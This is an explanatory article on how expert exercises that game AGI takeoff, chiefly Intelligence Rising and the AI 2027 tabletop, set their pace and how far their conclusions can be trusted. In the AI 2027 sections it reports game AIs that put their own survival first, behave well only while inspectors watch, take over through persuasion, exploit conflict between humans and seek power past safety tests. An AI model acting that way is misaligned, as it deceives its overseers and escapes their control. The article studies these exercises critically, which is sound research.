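# Gaming out AGI takeoff: how expert exercises are run and how far their conclusions about pace can be trusted

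## What takeoff speed is and what an exercise can say about it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Some writers measure it from the automation of AI research instead. Takeoff speed is how long the period lasts, measured between two named milestones. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so researchers, officials and forecasters explore it in advance by playing it as a game, rehearsing a single crisis from it, or writing its history as though it had already happened. Most of these exercises include a takeoff speed, and the main difficulty in interpreting them is finding out where that speed came from.

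The usual starting milestone for takeoff is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions of AGI vary, which changes the measured speed of takeoff. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define it as matching the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as human-level performance at most economically valuable work, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report that large language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked. A system that already equals the best humans is closer to the end of takeoff, so a forecaster using the stricter definition would probably record a later AGI and a shorter takeoff from the same events.

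Forecast dates are just as sensitive to wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour was sixty-nine years later, in 2116, partly because automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines.

A forecast date of this sort is a timeline, which is different from a takeoff speed. Two invented histories show that a slow takeoff can follow an early AGI and a fast takeoff can follow a late one. In the first, a company builds AGI in January 2028. The system can do a researcher's work, but running it costs more than the researcher does, and the chips and power stations that would make it cheap take years to build. AI companies don't hand their research over to it until January 2040, and superintelligence arrives in January 2048, 20 years after AGI.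 In the second, AGI arrives in March 2047, when the world has plenty of spare computing power. The company sets a million copies to work on AI research within weeks, and superintelligence arrives ten months after AGI, also in January 2048.

Takeoff lasts twenty years in the history with the early AGI date and ten months in the one with the late date. A forecast that gave only the date of superintelligence would fit both, though a government would have two decades to write laws for human-level machines in the first and less than a year in the second. Forecasters also need to name the milestones they measure between, because takeoff in the 2028 history lasts twenty years if measured from AGI but eight if measured from the automation of AI research.

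### What drives the pace

Exercise designers mostly work with three drivers. Capability gain is improvement in what AI systems can do, which designers may represent as a ladder of levels, a sequence of inventions or a series of dated announcements. Compute is the computing power available to train and run those systems. It grows only as fast as companies can buy chips, build data centres and secure electricity, so it is the most physical of the drivers and the easiest for a hostile state to interrupt. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware.

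Deployment, putting the systems to work, mostly affects how quickly the rest of society changes. Sarma and colleagues treat that as a separate disagreement from how quickly capabilities improve. But using AI to do AI research affects both, because it feeds back into capability. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems help with engineering and research, leading to better systems that are more able to create the next generation, until the cycle ends in an "intelligence explosion".

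Forecasters express the strength of this loop as a progress multiplier, the number of times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Suppose three successive generations of AI each need 12 months of research at the human pace. With multipliers of 1, 3 and 12, they take 12, 4 and 1 months, for a total of 17 months instead of 36. With multipliers of 1, 1.5 and 2, they take 26 months. The pace in an exercise that includes the loop therefore depends on what its designers believed about the multipliers. Outsiders have little evidence about them. Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains, and they add that AI companies are best placed to track it.

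### The forms of exercise and their ancestry

In a role-play game, teams act for governments and AI companies over several rounds that may cover years, as in Intelligence Rising, which is about competition to build advanced AI. In a crisis exercise, players face a single moment, such as the theft of a powerful model, and decide what they would do in the next hours or weeks. Both are usually tabletop exercises, which are facilitated sessions, mostly a few hours long, in which people play decision-makers and respond to a developing situation. A written scenario, such as the AI Futures Project's AI 2027, has no players and describes a sequence of future events. Its writers may offer it as a forecast, as one possibility among several or as a recommendation. A set of scenarios puts several such sequences side by side, often at different speeds.

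Written scenarios descend from the work of Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND who pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. According to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors, which popularised the technique in business. Planners in this tradition prepare for several plausible futures at once, including unlikely ones, and a scenario can be useful to them without a probability attached. An author who offers a dated scenario as a forecast makes the stronger claim that events are likely to unfold roughly as described.

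The Prussian army trained officers with war games in the nineteenth century. Frank and Bartels (2022), in *Adaptive Engagement for Undergoverned Spaces*, recount that defence analysts have used games for political and economic questions as well as battles since at least the 1950s. In that decade, two divisions of RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, use the two versions to illustrate a lasting split between quantitative and qualitative games. The rules of a quantitative game list the possible moves and fix their consequences, while players in a qualitative game may propose anything possible in real life and a moderator decides the result. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, criticised both kinds because nobody could replicate the free-form games and the rigid ones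 excluded any alternative the designer had not foreseen. Role-play about AI strategy began with free-form games. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried out an unstructured version in July 2017. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey he wrote before Intelligence Rising took shape, knew of no earlier participatory exercise on long-term AI futures.

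Avin also distinguishes scenario planning, in which participants explore a range of futures as one team, from wargaming, in which they take opposing roles to see what strategies emerge. The difference matters for pace because only opposed players have a motive to race or to sabotage somebody else's progress.

### Who decides what happens

The facilitator describes the opening situation, collects the players' actions, announces the results and moves the clock forward. Deciding the results is called adjudication, and the facilitator may do it by judgement alone, by dice or by a written rule. In a matrix game, the adjudicator works from a table of arguments or resources for and against an action. Some organisers appoint a separate person or group, called the white cell, to adjudicate so that players do not suspect the facilitator of bias. The adjudicator must also supply what wargamers call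 "nature", meaning plausible outside events that no player ordered, such as a riot or an accident.

Some exercises need no adjudication. In HAIWIRE, an open-source exercise about AI system failures that Hogan and Brennen used as a test case, participants draw an incident at random, then a series of developments, also at random, and respond to each. Their answers do not affect what comes next, so their decisions cannot speed up or slow down events. In an adjudicated game they can, but someone else decides by how much. A team may choose to cut off a rival's supply of chips, for example, but it is the facilitator who rules that this delays the rival by six months. Whoever decides that a round represents six months rather than two years also fixes how often human institutions can react while the technology advances.

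After the game, the facilitator and players hold a debrief to go over what happened and why. In an article on games in military education, Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, writes that players may learn incorrect things that are "deeply reinforced through the game play", and that they need activities afterwards to correct them. She is referring to role-playing games, where players bring in much of their own knowledge and the instructor cannot check all of it. An assumed takeoff speed seems as likely to stick as any other error. Someone who has spent an afternoon governing through a one-year takeoff has felt how short a year is, and may leave more confident that a real takeoff will last a year.

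### What policy games are for

In 2020 Bartels sorted the games that inform policy by purpose into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise as system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. These kinds differ considerably in how they bear on pace.

System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. They can bear directly on takeoff speed by showing what each expert thinks would limit it, such as chips or the time that experiments take. An ordinary survey records an expert's estimate but often not the reasons for it. A game still only shows what the players believe, though, and if they have all read the same few forecasts, their agreement adds little to those forecasts.

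A designer can run a game under different conditions and compare what players decide. If one group plays a one-year takeoff and another a ten-year takeoff, the designer learns how speed changes decisions, though not which speed to expect. The designer can also hold the starting speed constant and vary something else, such as an export ban, to see whether players then choose to slow down. Either comparison needs many runs. Hogan and Brennen ran a simulation with language models as the leaders of two invented countries, repeating it twenty times for each combination of temperaments. War broke out in one of the twenty runs with two doves, four of those with one hawk and fourteen of those with two hawks. They caution against trusting the raw probabilities, but war was clearly more common with more hawks. Twenty repetitions with human players take weeks, and designers seldom run even two games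 from identical starting conditions.

Players in innovation games look for options that break with current practice. They might find a new way to verify a pause in AI training, which would show one way development could be slowed but not how far anyone would use it. Bartels doubts that a single session can produce even a new option, because the US Naval War College's influential games between the world wars took decades of repetition with altered set-ups, and researchers worked on the results between rounds. Evaluation games test players' actions against a standard, such as whether a crisis team told the right people in time. Their designers have to set the speed of events beforehand, so the results provide no information about it.

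None of the four produces an estimate of pace, and the limits of gaming in general explain why. Frank and Bartels reproduce a scale by John Hanley that matches tools to problems. Statistical models suit problems with known measures and many observations. Game theory suits problems in which analysts know the actors, their choices and their payoffs. Games suit problems in which nobody yet knows the key elements or how they relate. Takeoff fits that last description rather well, which is a good reason to game it but also a reason to distrust any resulting number of months. Such a number requires a model of how capability, compute and research depend on one another, and people turn to games when they lack one. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that "gaming is not a solution method" and that its product is understanding. Researchers at the Hoover Institution likewise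 hold that wargames explain how and why an outcome came about but do not predict it.

### Assumed, changed or calculated

Advocates of gaming AI takeoff have conceded much of this. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a proposal on an online forum, recommended wargames for exploring timelines and takeoff because military wargame designers already include weapons that do not exist yet. When a commenter objected that AI was too speculative, its author agreed that such a game would have no predictive power at this stage. It would instead give people concrete situations to compare their models against.

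The proposal's military example shows the difficulty. Student teams each had $200 billion to invest across some 75 items before a simulated war, and the American team put a huge part of its money into quantum computing and got nothing for it. This is some evidence about the students' willingness to bet on a breakthrough, but none about quantum computers, because the game determined whether the bet succeeded.

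When designers set the rate of capability growth before an AI exercise begins, the pace is an assumption rather than a finding, though players can change it if the rules let them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, disruptions to the semiconductor supply chain slowed AI without stopping it. Such a result is evidence about what people in those roles may try, but the size of the slowdown comes from the rules or the facilitator. The pace may instead come from a separate calculation, based for instance on trends in compute and an estimate of the progress multiplier. The soundness of that calculation depends on its inputs, and more play or vivid writing doesn't improve it. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, recommends planning from the start how a game will connect with other research, for example by gaming first to find promising technologies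 and then modelling them.

An exercise's designers can assume its pace, its players can change it, or somebody can calculate it separately. Many exercises combine all three. A designer may take a baseline pace from somebody's calculation, double it to fit the session into an afternoon, and then let players slow it down. A reader therefore needs to know which of these sources produced the stated time and, if there were several, how much each contributed.

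## Games in which players buy progress on a technology tree

In Intelligence Rising, each team spends research capacity to advance along a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which finishing one opens the next. The players' decisions therefore affect how soon the most powerful systems appear, whereas the pace of the AI 2027 exercise starts from a forecast timetable. But the designers of Intelligence Rising chose how much research capacity each step requires, how many years a turn represents and how many turns fit into a session, and those choices limit the possible dates before play begins.

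The game had no technology tree at first. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 early events, mostly free-form, with between 3 and 70 participants. Games ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In one session, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The session ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, press reports that somebody had built AGI, and China preparing a small city on Mars. The facilitator determined technological progress in that session, including the date of AGI. A tree moves much of that judgement into rules written beforehand. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reports on its *Intelligence Rising* page that fixed rules made sessions more consistent and less dependent on an expert facilitator.

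### One turn

Players usually form four teams, two for the governments of the United States and China and two for companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. By March 2025 the companies could include OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Each turn takes about half an hour and represents two years.

The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two policy actions. These can be almost anything its government or company could do in reality, from offering visas to researchers to blockading an island. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers' introductory slides for players, requires at least one of the two to be public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two makes attention scarce. Each team must also assign all of its "AI talent", a single number that covers researchers, data and computing power, to research or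 to products, and may do so in secret.

The facilitator tracks each team's budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power (used to hack and to resist hacking). A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10, and everyone loses if it falls to 0.

Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the choices at once by rolling six-sided dice. A five or a six is a success. In the 2020 rules, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent assigned to it. The chance of at least one success is 33 per cent with one die, 70 per cent with three and 91 per cent with six.

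In a hypothetical second turn, the US team publicly offers visas to AI researchers and secretly strengthens its cyber defences. The Chinese team announces a research fund while secretly trying to break into Alphabet's servers. Alphabet recruits staff, lobbies Washington, and assigns five of its six units of talent to language models and one to safety. The facilitator rolls dice for each action, tells the Chinese team privately whether the break-in worked, and announces the public results. If a new product has put people out of work and nobody has addressed the job losses, global stability falls. The game then advances two years.

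### The top of the tree and the safety roll

The tree used in most of the published games has two lanes, each with successive levels. One lane covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, here in increasingly complex environments. In the slides, a team that develops the level-one "general language model" gains a unit of talent, while a product that continues a user's text adds to its budget and automated propaganda adds to its soft power. The extra talent gives the team another die on the next turn, which is a small version of the feedback loop between AI and AI research.

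The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. One form is AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, a narrower definition than most writers use. The other is comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised systems together do what a general one would. A team wins by developing either form safely. It can also win by raising one of its powers, or its budget, three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn.

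Whether a level-four system is safe depends on another roll. Companies often ignore safety research until late in the game, then hurry to catch up before they deploy. Facilitators have differed somewhat in how they decide how safe a system is. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everybody. If each system had, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of being safe, three deployed together would have only a 51 per cent chance of all being safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators typically roll even when all the players have kept to an agreement to wait for safe technology, because nobody knows whether the safety problem has a robust solution.

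The roll also ends the game at about the point where most forecasters start measuring takeoff. The game has no level between AGI and superintelligence, so no session can produce an estimate of how long that interval lasts. Intelligence Rising does produce a timeline to level four, and the talent bonuses speed up progress somewhat along the way.

### How costs and turns set the date

A small example shows how the game's rules and numbers produce its timeline. The dice rule and the two-year turn come from the game, and the other numbers are illustrative. A company puts all six of its units of talent into climbing the tree. It rolls six dice, each with a one-in-three chance of success, so it averages two successes per turn. Levels one and two require two successes each, and levels three and four require four each. At that average rate, the company needs one turn for each of the first two levels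 and two turns for each of the next two, so it reaches level four at the end of turn six, in year 12.

If each completed level adds three units of talent, the company averages two successes in the first turn, then three, four and five. That is enough to finish a level every turn and reach the top in year 8. The next table shows what happens if the designer changes the costs or the length of a turn while the company plays the same way.

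| Illustrative case | Turns to level four | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent stays at six | 6 | 12 |
| Each level adds three talent | 4 | 8 |
| Each level adds three talent, all costs doubled | 8 | 16 |
| Each level adds three talent, one-year turns | 4 | 4 |

These are averages, and a lucky company can do better. But if teams may research only what is open when the turn begins, they can't climb more than one level per turn. Four levels then take at least four turns, or eight years, even for a company with a hundred units of talent. The company whose talent stays at six has about one chance in 240 of climbing four levels in four turns.

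The length of the session limits how slowly players can progress through the tree. The slides allow four to six rounds, or 8 to 12 years, and CSER describes exercises that frequently cover 10 to 14 years. In the example with doubled costs, level four would arrive in year 16, after the game had ended. A facilitator who wants players to face the decision to deploy needs a tree that they can finish in one session. The game takes four to five hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to design a much shorter one had not worked.

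Players can move the date within these limits by hiring, stealing, sabotaging or using talent for something else. The baseline is an assumption, as its designers openly acknowledge. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the "sped-up timeline" among the game's limitations. They explained that they could not run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100, that fast change made the game more engaging, and that decision-makers would most need the practice if transformation came within decades. They warned players about the bias in every debrief. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that they set progress faster than their own median estimates so that participants would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected.

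They also report that by 2024 the sped-up rate had turned out "surprisingly more accurate" than the one they had believed in. This is an informal judgement by the people who built the tree, and only the tree's lower levels could have been compared with events by then. If they are right, the tree has some merit as a forecast, but by accident, because the designers chose the rate for teaching purposes. They chose it before the first structured session, so it was not a result of play.

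### The study of 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, and had 20 to 60 participants each. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players. The groups included four AI companies, two insurers, seven think tanks or charities, and a larger number of university courses, training programmes and student groups.

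In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training for such work. The authors think this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. But many players also already knew the arguments for rapid progress and for racing between companies, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of what a cabinet minister would do.

The paper draws on the reflections of Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who between them facilitated all 43 games, rather than on coded recordings or counts of events. The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing its early, middle, late and closing stages and ranking eleven themes by how much they had featured, but forms exist for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had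 not facilitated, gave each of the three a document containing his own forms to refresh his memory. Each then listed his answers to three questions about lessons, recurring storylines and changes in his own views. They sorted these answers into clusters in a session led by Saeri.

The study is therefore a structured account of what three experienced people remember. Most of its findings are worded as "often", "in most games" or "in quite a few", and a reader cannot tell whether "often" means half the sessions or four-fifths. For at least some of the games, the evidence is a memory up to four years old, and dramatic endings are probably easier to remember than uneventful games. Claims that something happened in almost all games or in none are less affected by this problem.

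### Testing the findings against the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report several findings about pace. One is that more than one team often reaches level four on the last turn, a pattern they call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". If the same happened in the real world, a government would have to deal with several transformative systems at once.

The rules contribute a good deal to ties between teams and to the arrival of radically transformative AI on the last turn. Each turn covers two years and the facilitator announces all results together, so a lead of almost two years can become a tie. This happens, for example, if one company finishes in January of year 11 and its rival in December of year 12. Once a team publishes a breakthrough, others can build on it, and the facilitator can also introduce a breakthrough as an independent discovery. Players who know that the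 session is nearly over have no reason to save their talent for later turns. In the free-form version, according to CSER, play typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged, so its arrival on the last turn was almost true by definition.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the theft of AI models or research secrets as one of the most common events in all the games, and a theft during the last turn can bring a second team level with the leader. The rules permit stealing but don't require it, so the many attempts are some evidence that a competitor that had fallen behind would look for a way to steal, however long the lead.

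The finding that chip shortages slow AI without stopping it also comes from a mixture of sources. In around a third of the most recent games, competition over computing power was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the factories of TSMC, the world's leading maker of advanced chips. American companies then advanced much more slowly than before. The players chose this target, which shows that people in these roles see chips as the leader's weak point.

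Computing power is part of a team's talent, and the facilitator decides how far a blockade reduces it. The team keeps rolling dice as long as it has any talent left. If a blockade halves the talent of the illustrative company, which otherwise stays at six, during turns three and four, the company loses two successes, or one turn's work, and reaches level four in year 14 instead of year 12. The result can therefore only be "slowed but not stopped" unless the facilitator removes all of the team's talent or the session ends first. The facilitators also assumed that TSMC's new factories in Arizona would be running by 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote, they expected 2028, and they acknowledged that a real blockade could do more damage than the ones in their games. A participant later asked for a separate mechanism for computing power, and they added one.

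The game's designers report that governments fell behind companies, but they acknowledge designing the game so that "unless governments take proactive action on regulation or foresight, companies will race ahead". Products create problems, which the rules call concerns, and states then have to deal with them. In most games this cycle repeated several times and the governments never caught up. By the fourth turn, stability had typically dropped from 7 to 2 or 3.

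Research also continues every turn without using up a policy action, whereas a law or an inspection regime uses one of the two actions a government has in each two-year turn. The United States therefore has ten actions over the game's five turns, which represent a decade, and US players often used some of them to try to influence the elections held every second turn. A real government can regulate AI, negotiate a treaty and fight an election in the same month. It may well still be slower than a company, but the gap in the game partly reflects the number of actions the designers allowed.

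How the players used their ten actions is more informative. They could have pursued the most advanced systems early, but they mostly didn't. Some government teams were still working on disinformation and data rules when companies were already pursuing level four. Some teams also took strong action on safety early in the game and then turned to other goals. Real governments could make the same mistake even if the companies were slower.

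The strongest finding about players' willingness to slow down is that no team ever delayed deploying a level-four system because of immediate safety concerns. Facilitators explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost all games, and many players had backgrounds that made them aware of the danger. The rules allowed either choice, so this result is less directly built into the game than the race between companies and governments. But the setting still encouraged players to deploy, because deploying a safe system wins the game, a player who gambles with humanity's survival risks only losing a game, and a rival may deploy on the same turn.

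Players were more willing to slow down earlier in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that pausing before anybody reached AGI frequently led to better endings, though they thought such caution might be less realistic. Players formally agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity broke the agreement. The facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to comply or defect, which made defection easier if the parties had put little work into verification. Being asked may also have given some players the idea of defecting. These results suggest that people would agree to a pause more readily before AGI is close. They don't show how many years a pause would add to a real timeline, which depends on things the tree leaves out, such as how fast companies outside the agreement could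 catch up.

### Designers who also facilitate and report

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran every session and wrote the study, which states most of these limits. They concede that they may have pushed the game's stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. They exchanged lessons between games, so their reflections are not independent. They describe themselves as similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The players had mostly heard of the game by word of mouth and tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe and North America. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain and 7 in the United States.

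The overlap of roles matters for pace because the same few people set the costs of the tree, ruled on how much a blockade or a theft was worth, decided whether an outside company made a discovery, and later chose which patterns to report. An error at one stage was therefore unlikely to be corrected at the next. The tree ran faster than they expected the world to, so it would be unfair to conclude that they simply wrote their own forecast into the game. But running the game seems to have affected them too. They report that it gave them a more visceral experience of rapid progress, as they hoped it would for the players.

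They defend Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, but one that is also useful for exploring plausible futures because players may attempt almost anything. This reasonably answers the complaint that the game doesn't predict. A flight simulator with too many engine failures can still train pilots, and a two-year turn that overstates the speed of AI can still teach an official how much harder it is to write a treaty at the end of a race than at the beginning. Avin and colleagues made a bolder claim for role-play as a forecasting method, citing experiments in which people who acted out a conflict predicted its outcome better than people who only thought about it. Those experiments concern decisions between opponents and don't support the costs on a technology tree.

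CSER lists, among the game's aims, making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to government and corporate policy teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe it succeeds. They saw large changes in players' beliefs and found that play often conveyed the size and speed of a possible transformation better than abstract discussion did. But when a player becomes more open to a transformation within ten years, the facilitator can't tell whether the player has corrected a complacent view or absorbed a designer's assumption.

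CSER describes surveying participants before and after the exercise and observing them during it. In the 43-game study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues present changes in players' beliefs only as facilitators' impressions. They refer to a separate evaluation by Lara Mani and others, based on surveys and interviews, which was forthcoming when they wrote. Such surveys can establish whether players leave with shorter timelines and whether the change lasts, but because they measure persuasion, they cannot show whether the technology tree is accurate.

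CSER lists five versions of the game, including an educational board game and free-form role-plays for large groups and for senior decision-makers. In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which reflects research on how to govern the most advanced AI systems. They excluded games that used it from the 43. Those games could provide a useful comparison, because the players in the 43 had to invent their own policies when governments were found to lag, and the authors thought many of them struggled to be creative enough. If governments with a policy tree kept up with companies on an unchanged technology tree, much of the lag in the earlier games would have come from a shortage of ideas. If they still fell behind, the next thing to vary would be the number of actions per turn.

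## Games that follow a forecast timetable

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, runs a tabletop exercise in which AI improves on a schedule taken from its own scenario, AI 2027, published in April 2025. The AI becomes more capable every round unless someone stops it, and the players spend the session deciding how to respond. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players have to buy each advance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI.

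### How a session runs

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the organisers have run more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company. China has stolen a copy, and AI is already speeding up research on both sides. A theft in Intelligence Rising shows what a team chose to do, but the organisers of this game wrote the theft into the opening.

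Adler (2025) described in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, an afternoon game in which he played the AI. A member of the AI 2027 team facilitated. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, with one playing the US president, another a chief of staff and another the entire AI safety community. Other sessions have had players for China, Europe and the heads of AI companies.

Adler began by rolling dice to determine the values of his character, an AI. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity. Each round took 30 minutes and represented a few months. Between rounds, the AI became more capable, including at training even more powerful systems, at the pace forecast in AI 2027. The other players pursued their own characters' goals, drawing on what they knew about AI and national security.

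In a hypothetical round set in the summer of 2027, the president orders inspectors into the company's data centres. China offers a treaty, and the company's chief executive assigns more copies of the AI to research. The AI's player privately tells the facilitator that it will behave well while the inspectors are watching. The facilitator decides what each action achieves, moves the date forward three months and announces what the AI can now do.

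One participant estimated that the game starts about nine months before superintelligence. Each round covers three months, so the players have three rounds to change the outcome.

The organisers chose April 2027 because they feel it is the last point in their scenario that is anything like a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene much before a company has automated research engineering, and they doubt that any company's security will soon be good enough to keep China out. The game therefore covers the part of the forecast they trust least. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes the pace of 2027 as roughly a median guess and says it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

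For a nine-month game, that range runs from less than two months to almost four years. At the fast end, superintelligence would arrive before the end of the first three-month round. At the slow end, the game would take 15 rounds, or seven and a half hours, which is too long for a four-hour session. Players who follow the standard timetable experience one speed from this range, and they can't learn from playing whether it is the right one.

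### Quick rulings and the timing of persuasion

With a dozen players acting in each half-hour round, the facilitator has to work quickly. If ten minutes of the round go to rulings, each player's action gets 50 seconds. One person who had played both this exercise and a much shorter one wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies, and complained that both games depended on whatever the game master had time to decide on the spot. The shorter game took an hour and a half and that session of the AI Futures exercise took more than six hours, but the player learned about as much from each.

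The facilitator's hurried rulings affect the pace of a game because some of them are estimates of delay. For example, the facilitator may have to decide quickly how long sabotage of a data centre would set its owner back, which an engineer might spend days working out. That estimate may determine whether the players agree a treaty in time.

Another difficulty is that a human plays the AI. Adler, who played it, points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's. The timetable makes the AI more capable every round, but the player's own abilities don't change, so a pause that defeats the player might fail against the system they represent. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's plans succeed more easily, but then the facilitator's beliefs about superintelligence determine the result.

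The order in which abilities appear also has a large effect on how the game goes. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #92*, his weekly review of AI news, described an early version he played at a conference in November 2024, in which the organisers set the takeoff in 2026. He concluded that assumptions about technical progress mattered a lot, "especially the point at which some abilities (such as superhuman persuasiveness) emerge".

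Suppose an AI becomes brilliant at persuasion in round one and at research in round three. By the time its research is dangerous, it has been advising the president for six months and can argue against a pause. If it gains the two abilities in the opposite order, the president faces the same decision with human advisers. Both games could have the same forecast date for superintelligence, but the players would have a much better chance of delaying it in the second.

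A participant in a later session came away thinking that AIs could in effect take over through persuasion early on, when they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. In the game, everyone with power needed an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs exploited any conflict between humans. Persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous, because the people it influenced might rewrite its instructions to suit its values. But the participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the game. A reader of Mowshowitz's account suggested rolling dice for such uncertain assumptions, as the organisers already do for the AI's values. Then at least the sessions wouldn't all rely on the same guess.

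### What players can slow down

Players start from the timetable but can depart from it. The most direct way is to negotiate a pause, though its effect depends on how many developers obey it. Suppose players agree to a six-month pause three months into a nine-month timetable. If everybody stops, superintelligence arrives in month 15. If one leading company secretly continues at half speed, it makes three months of progress during the pause and finishes in month 12.

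The players in Mowshowitz's game agreed to a pause near the end. He thought it was too loose to work, and that the AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one. The game ended well only because a die roll at the start had given the AIs good values. He thought the same decisions would have led to disaster with misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and he considered such AIs far more likely. The good ending is therefore not evidence that the players slowed AI development.

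He also noticed that the players were strongly drawn to handing decisions to the AIs. The AIs only had to seem helpful, because players who didn't delegate expected to lose to rivals who did. Delegating speeds up events by removing the time people take to decide. The players' readiness to delegate is also a plausible finding about human behaviour, since the rules left them free to refuse.

Players can also attack the supply of computing power. In one session, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's stock of AI chips. This made Taiwan even more important, because a month of its production was now a larger share of the remaining stock. For example, if the world's stock equalled 24 months of Taiwanese output and the missiles destroyed three-quarters of it, one month's output would rise from about 4 per cent of the stock to about 17 per cent, and replacing the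 losses would take 18 months. The participant who reported the session noted that the discovery of a far more efficient kind of AI could have a similar effect without an attack, if it needed a new type of chip.

According to the AI Futures Project, Taiwan is invaded in some sessions, and a few have escalated to a world war. Losing Taiwan's factories slows AI more when the timetable is longer. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, and that a blockade stops all growth. After nine months, developers would have about 60 per cent of the chips they would have had without the blockade. If the same takeoff ran at a fifth of the speed, it would last 45 months, and they would end with about 7 per cent. A blockade that matters little in the standard game could therefore be decisive in a slower one, so if players conclude that chip supply hardly matters, that may only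 reflect the speed the organisers chose.

### A worried America and a worried China

One participant played two variants of the exercise that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, the US administration was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government, and it found American dominance of AI as unacceptable as the risk of extinction. Players had the AI companies, the safety community and Europe behave as they expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

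The participant attributed this to bargaining power. An American government that proposes a pause is giving up a race it would probably win, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. China made a counterproposal in that game, but even trading partners such as Brazil wouldn't back it because they were afraid of opposing the United States. In "Optimal China", China had fewer chips, less influence abroad, and nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about an AI takeover. An organiser thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again, though China had little time to do anything in the roughly nine months before superintelligence.

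The comparison supports the claim that a pause is easier to obtain when the leading country wants one. The reasoning about bargaining power is persuasive on its own, and people playing the other countries in the games responded roughly in line with it.

But the two sessions may have differed in more than which government was worried. The AI's player draws the AI's goals from a range of possibilities, and in "Optimal China" the AI sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. Different goals might have led to a warning and then a pause. The choice of players can also matter. Mowshowitz had heard that the one group with something like a national security background reached a rather hopeful result.

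Two games also can't show how often pauses succeed. If the chance of success were one in two under either government, a pause would succeed in the first game and fail in the second a quarter of the time. A few dozen runs of each variant would settle that question for this group of players. No number of runs would show how fast AI improves when nobody intervenes, because every run would take that speed from the same forecast. The organisers could run China's variant again with superintelligence 45 months away to find out whether China failed for lack of leverage or lack of time.

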